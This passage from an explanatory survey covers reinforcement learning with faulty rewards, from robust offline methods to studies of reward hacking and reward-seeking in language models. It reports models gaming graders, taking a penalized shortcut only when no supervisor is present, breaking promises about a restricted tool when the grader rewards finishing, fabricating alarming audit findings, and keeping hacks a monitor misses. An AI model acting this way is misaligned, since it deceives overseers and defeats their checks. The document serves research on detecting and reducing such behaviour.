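The defence recovers about 60% of the score lost to the attack, and lowers the score by 0.08 if there was no attack. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence's true score is never lower than its score on the observed rewards, so the agent can calculate a guaranteed minimum. These results depend on knowing the attacker's margin or an upper limit on it. If the designer sets the limit too low, the defence treats the observed rewards as if they were accurate.

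### Reward critics

When more than half the rewards are false, neither a trimmed average nor a median is reliable, but the most common value may still be correct. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) use this idea in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*. They divide the range of rewards into bins and train a network, the *reward critic*, to predict how often rewards fall in each bin for a given state, action and next state. The agent then learns from a reward shifted into the most common bin. Because the critic is a network, it can also use data from similar situations.

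Suppose there are ten bins and a fault moves 70% of rewards into other bins at random. The true bin keeps 30% of the readings, and each of the others gets about 8%. The critic can find the right bin even though most readings are wrong.

The method assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the true reward, and it works only if the true bin stays the most common. Neither condition holds for the bucket, because the error depends on the agent's location and the true bin may never appear there. A critic trained on those readings would confidently predict the false reward.

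A second version sets the number of bins and the range of rewards automatically. On four simulated robots with up to 70% of rewards changed, it had the top score or came within 5% of it in 44 of 48 settings. The best earlier method did so in about a quarter of them.

On clean rewards, PPO with the critic scored 4% lower than PPO alone on Walker2d, the same on Reacher, 3% higher on HalfCheetah and 30% higher on Hopper. The gain on Hopper is probably not due to better reward estimates, because PPO alone also improved there when the researchers added noise to its rewards. They think the noise helped it to explore. With one mild kind of noise on HalfCheetah, PPO scored 16% lower with the critic than without it.

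### Corrupted datasets

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. This means it can't drift towards a faulty state during training and fill its data with false readings, but it also can't go back to check a suspicious reading.

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) corrupted 30% of the recorded steps for three simulated robots. They altered the states, actions, rewards or next states, either at random or in ways designed to do harm. Of the existing methods, *implicit Q-learning* (IQL) was the most robust. It imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem to have worked well, so false values can mislead it only about which recorded actions to copy.

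Their version, Robust IQL, makes three changes. It puts all the state measurements on the same scale. It trains several value networks and uses one of their lower estimates, which reduces the influence of data on which the networks disagree. It also uses the *Huber loss*, which helped most. Under this loss, a large error counts in proportion to its size instead of its square, so extreme values affect the estimates less.

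In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each percentage is the drop from a method's own score on clean data.

| Method | Random corruption | Harmful corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 23.7 (−0.4%) | 20.5 (−13%) |
| IQL | 43.6 (−31%) | 33.1 (−46%) |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 (−17%) | 56.2 (−22%) |

Random corruption barely lowers plain imitation's score because the method ignores rewards, but that score is low to begin with. Judging by the figures, Robust IQL seems to do at least as well as IQL on clean data. Its weakness is corrupted states. On HalfCheetah with random state errors, it scored 27.3, below plain imitation's 33.4.

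The theory is less reassuring than the experiments. Yang and colleagues prove that corruption adds an error to IQL proportional to √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total amount of corruption and N is the number of recorded steps. They call IQL robust because this error vanishes as the dataset grows, if ζ grows more slowly than N. But if the share of false steps stays at 30%, as in their tests, ζ grows as fast as N and the error remains.

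Later work tries to repair the data. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) trains a network on whole sequences of experience and corrects the data as it learns. This works for actions and rewards, but states have too many dimensions to correct easily. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also addressed corrupted states. They first tried deleting every corrupted step, which they could identify because they had added the corruption themselves. Even this perfect filter didn't fully restore performance, especially with small datasets, because it left gaps in the sequences.

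Their method removes the noise with diffusion models:

1. Add so much noise to all the data that honest and corrupted steps look nearly alike, and train a first model on the result.
2. Use that model to estimate how much noise each original step contains, and flag the noisiest.
3. Train a second model on the remaining steps.
4. Use the second model to repair the flagged steps, and give the repaired dataset to any offline learning algorithm.

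With the repaired datasets, several algorithms, including Robust IQL, scored close to their results on clean data. These tests corrupted the data by adding noise to some of the steps, which is the kind of corruption the models are built to detect. If every recording from one cell had the same false reading, the first model would have no basis for flagging it.

Even noise remains an unsolved problem. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that robust algorithms still fail when states, or several kinds of data at once, are corrupted. They improved both IQL and Robust IQL by changing only the training procedure, so that it favours network parameters that can change slightly with little harm. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) deals with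 agents that learn first from a corrupted dataset and then from corrupted live experience. During live learning, the agent chooses where to go next, so it can return to a faulty state and collect more false data.

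## Language models when reward and intended goal differ

Most of the agents discussed so far started training with no information about what a tomato or a bucket is. A language model has already been trained on text about both, and about graders, unit tests and reward hacking. It might use this information to infer what its designer wants or where its score comes from.

### The tomato garden as text

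Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models a text version of the garden. At each step, a model received the map as a grid of symbols, along with its own symbol, the available moves and its last four steps. Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps, with no training on the task.

| Model | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
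| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

If the scoring matches DeepMind's released program, each step under the bucket adds about half a point to the difference between the two scores. GPT-5-mini would then have spent about 20 of its 50 steps there, GPT-4.1-mini about 15 and Qwen3-Thinking about 8.

Qwen3-Instruct's identical scores suggest that it never used the bucket, but it did not water the plants well either. An agent that stood still in the open for 50 steps would earn about 3 points from the plants that start out wet. Qwen3-Instruct earned only about 2 points more than that, and the other three models earned less than 1 point more.

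These scores are weak evidence that any model preferred reward to the goal, because the prompts left out the goal. Çağatan and Zhao omitted it partly to keep the models from recognising a well-known test and imitating the right answer. But a model that hasn't been told to water tomatoes may stand under a bucket for that reason alone. All four models also date from 2025.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal in only one world, a grid version of the boat race. The boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the intended goal is to complete laps. Qwen3-Thinking earned a true reward of 48 without being told to complete laps, so Çağatan and Zhao conclude that a capable model can infer the task from the map and that missing instructions aren't the main problem. But the instruction raised Qwen3-Instruct's true reward by 31 points, from −9 to 22. Without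 the instruction, Qwen3-Instruct's observed reward was −20, so it was failing on both measures more than it was gaming the reward.

A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another of the worlds, a tile may shut the agent down, and the agent is supposed to allow this. Qwen3-Thinking got about the highest possible score there, but only because it mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it.

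### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds, leaving out the tomato garden. Their main algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt a task several times, compares the rewards, and makes the higher-reward attempts more likely.

Before training, the models scored badly on both observed and true reward, without the later gap between them. After training, the two largest models had learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile in the boat race, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50.

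In a second world, a short cut crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The penalty is always subtracted from the true reward, but it is subtracted from the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Observed reward ended about 15 points above true reward for the 14-billion-parameter model and for two of the three runs with 7-billion-parameter models. A model that took the short cut every time the supervisor was absent, and never otherwise, would show an average gap of 15 points.

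Çağatan and Zhao tried credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied output, but none of these changed the outcome. They attribute it to a failure of exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding loop at once and so never tried a lap. GRPO can reinforce only what a model tries. The boat-race result is therefore weak evidence of what the models would choose if they had experienced both options.

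The pattern also appears outside gridworlds. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including a proxy score and a reward that the model could tamper with. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

If a model earns a high observed reward but leaves the tomatoes dry, that outcome alone doesn't reveal why it behaved as it did. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer.

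Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. The boat in the lagoon hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. Suppose a model notices that it could pass its unit tests by hard-coding the expected answers. If it holds back only because a grader would probably object, it is seeking reward without hacking. If it uses the trick because it expects a higher score, it is doing both. A model that solves the problem without thinking about the score is doing neither.

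A model that behaves as intended only to get reward from the grader is hard to identify by watching it. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the model acts like one that follows its designer's intentions. Its behaviour differs only if it starts to expect a different reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created that situation by training models on false documents. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A model's "belief" here is a claim that it acts on as if it were true. The method has four steps:

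1. Invent a world in which the grader that scores the model's code prefers one style and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, which are two equally good ways to build a list in Python.
2. Have a language model turn each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
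4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often they use comprehensions.

The measure is

rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops.

A positive gap means the model favored the grader over the opposing side, which was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.

The method needs an opposing party because teaching models only one party's preference caused a problem in the team's early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model trying to please users might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

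The grader's preference was left out of the prompt, although stating it there would have been simpler. Many of the claims were absurd, such as a company's leadership insisting on for-loops, and a model might treat them as false or as signs of a test.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a second reward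 hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking only weakly.

### Early and late versions of o3

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the leadership, though the trend's strength varied between sets. When neither party was the grader, the model's choices changed much less across versions.

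Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

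| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A percentage already close to 0 or 100 can't get much closer, so the researchers compared log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), for the coding tasks. On that scale, the gap in the promise task grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Whether it behaved well depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A gardening agent like this might water the plants if it believed someone was counting the wet ones, and use the bucket if it believed its reward depended only on the camera.

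The gap between the columns is more informative than the percentages, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues think this probably happened because so much text about promises made honesty more salient. They also can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured one party. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. A second test, in which the model suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

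The researchers considered reading the models' written reasoning, but counting mentions of the grader would have understated how often the models aimed their actions at it. In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

The trend may not hold for other models. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but Højmark and colleagues measured the rise in only one training run, so the failed replication is still some evidence against a general trend. They do cite a related finding by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning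 about graders grew during training, but this shows awareness of graders and doesn't directly measure reward-seeking.

### How training spreads a strategy

Some researchers now use ideas from population genetics to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will spread. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour gains weight with each batch of training in proportion to

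π × A,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and A is its average *advantage*, meaning how far its reward is above the average for the same task. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations higher than the alternatives, A is (1 − π)g, and the growth is proportional to π(1 − π)g.

A behaviour found in 10% of attempts therefore grows about 90 times as fast as an equally rewarding one found in 0.1%. A behaviour that never occurs doesn't grow, as with laps in the boat race. Crediting individual steps couldn't fix that, because there were no laps to credit. The Beam developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was useful on its own for predicting its later course, but that including its advantage made their predictions more accurate.

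*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking should win this competition. In each training environment, the model's expected reward is

p × S + (1 − p) × L,

where p is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about the reward. S is the average reward of such attempts, and L is the average reward of the others. Training can raise p, S or L. The skills behind L are *local*, so knowing where the watering can is kept doesn't help with a programming task. Asking what the grader is counting could help with both.

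Suppose a designer has 1,000 rounds of training. With a single garden, all 1,000 rounds can improve the local skills, which may catch up with S before reward-seeking has spread. With 100 different tasks, each set of local skills gets only ten rounds. Reward-seeking can still improve in all 1,000, because what is learned in one task carries over to the rest. More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it takes for reward-seeking to win, and on logarithmic scales the boundary is close to a straight line. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer triples the number of environments required, making it a hundred times rarer multiplies that number by about nine.

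These results assume that reasoning about reward helps from the beginning and transfers well between tasks. The toy model also omits an important alternative strategy, which is to work out what the designer wants. This is also a general skill, so varied training should spread it too. The two strategies can earn the same reward on tasks where the grader is right, but reward-seeking earns more where the grader is wrong. On this view, varied training is a danger mainly when the graders are faulty.

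Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they compare different amounts of training rather than different levels of variety.

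### Graders that make mistakes

The growth formula also helps explain why random grading errors did Qwen2.5-7B little harm, while the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" ruined a model's training. Random errors give no particular kind of wrong answer an advantage over right ones, so training doesn't make any such kind more common. The "python" rule gave a large advantage to answers containing that word.

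Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, with a grader they actually meant to use. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models and find behaviours hidden in their instructions. One reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, and another was a yes-or-no judgement on targets with a planted behaviour. Haiku learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

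Two changes helped:

- A judge compared two investigations of the same target, instead of scoring each one separately. This was harder to exploit, presumably because a judge that is too generous to both investigations still ranks them correctly.
- Some of the targets had nothing to hide. Without them, the auditor raised too many false alarms.

In the best version, the second kind of training made up half of each batch. The auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. The innocent targets provided cases where an alarming report was known to be wrong, which the original rewards lacked.

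Another common correction is to penalise whatever a monitor flags as a suspected hack. Monitors make mistakes too, and a model trained against one may end up with only the hacks that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without a penalty. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete at the end.

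Deleting the separate parameters could remove hacks that the monitor had never flagged, perhaps because those parameters had learned to hack in general and not just in the flagged ways. The models still learned the intended task. So far, GRAFT has been tested only with small models and simple monitors.

### One-bit danger signals

A designer who can't repair the reward may still be able to add a small, reliable signal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests how small that signal can be. In its method, EPO-Safe, a language model plans its moves in a gridworld and then gets one bit per step showing whether that step was dangerous. The bit comes from the true reward, which the model never sees. After three episodes, the model reviews what happened and writes a set of rules for its next attempts. It carries only these rules forward, and its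 parameters never change.

Gallego compared this with a fixed prompt and with a version that reviewed its episodes using only the observed reward. The tests covered five gridworlds, but not the tomato garden. The table gives the median true reward over three runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after three rounds.

| World | What the agent should do | Danger signal | Observed reward only | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
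| Side effects | Avoid pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off switch | Leave the shutdown mechanism alone | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | Avoid the penalty tile at all times | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | Complete laps | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | Avoid an item that makes its moves random | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With the signal, Claude did at least as well as the alternatives in every world. In two worlds, the signal led to lower observed reward than reviewing the observed reward alone (43 versus 45 in the side-effects world and 27 versus 37 in the absent-supervisor world). Final results were just as good when the model got only one bit per *episode*, though it sometimes needed an extra round.

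Gallego claims that reviewing only the observed reward makes models hack it. In the boat race, the most striking case, even the median *observed* reward fell, from 10 to −5, so the model had found a worse policy rather than traded the goal for a higher score. The side-effects world is better evidence, since the agent there gave up true reward for slightly more observed reward.

The signal in these tests was always right, so Gallego also added false alarms to between 5% and 50% of the harmless steps. At 50%, true reward was on average only 15% lower than with a clean signal, but that average includes worlds where the agent barely needed the signal. In the side-effects world, true reward fell from 43 to 35 once 10% of harmless steps set off an alarm. In the absent-supervisor world, it fell from 41 to 17 at 20%. The agent got the same scores with no danger signal, so the false alarms had removed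 the signal's whole benefit in both worlds. The signal kept a benefit over both alternatives at every noise level only in the off-switch world.

Repetition helps the model filter out false alarms. At a 50% false-alarm rate, a harmless move has a 12.5% chance of triggering an alarm in all of three episodes, but only a 0.2% chance in all of nine. Some of the rules Claude wrote therefore treated a move as dangerous only if it had triggered an alarm in at least two episodes. In the boat race, true reward collapsed at 5% false alarms but recovered at 10% and above. Gallego suspects that a few false alarms are more misleading than many because the model treats the signal as reliable. With so few runs, the result could also be due to chance.

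All the errors in these tests were false alarms. A danger sensor that relied on the view from under the bucket would make the opposite error and raise no alarm while the plants dried out.
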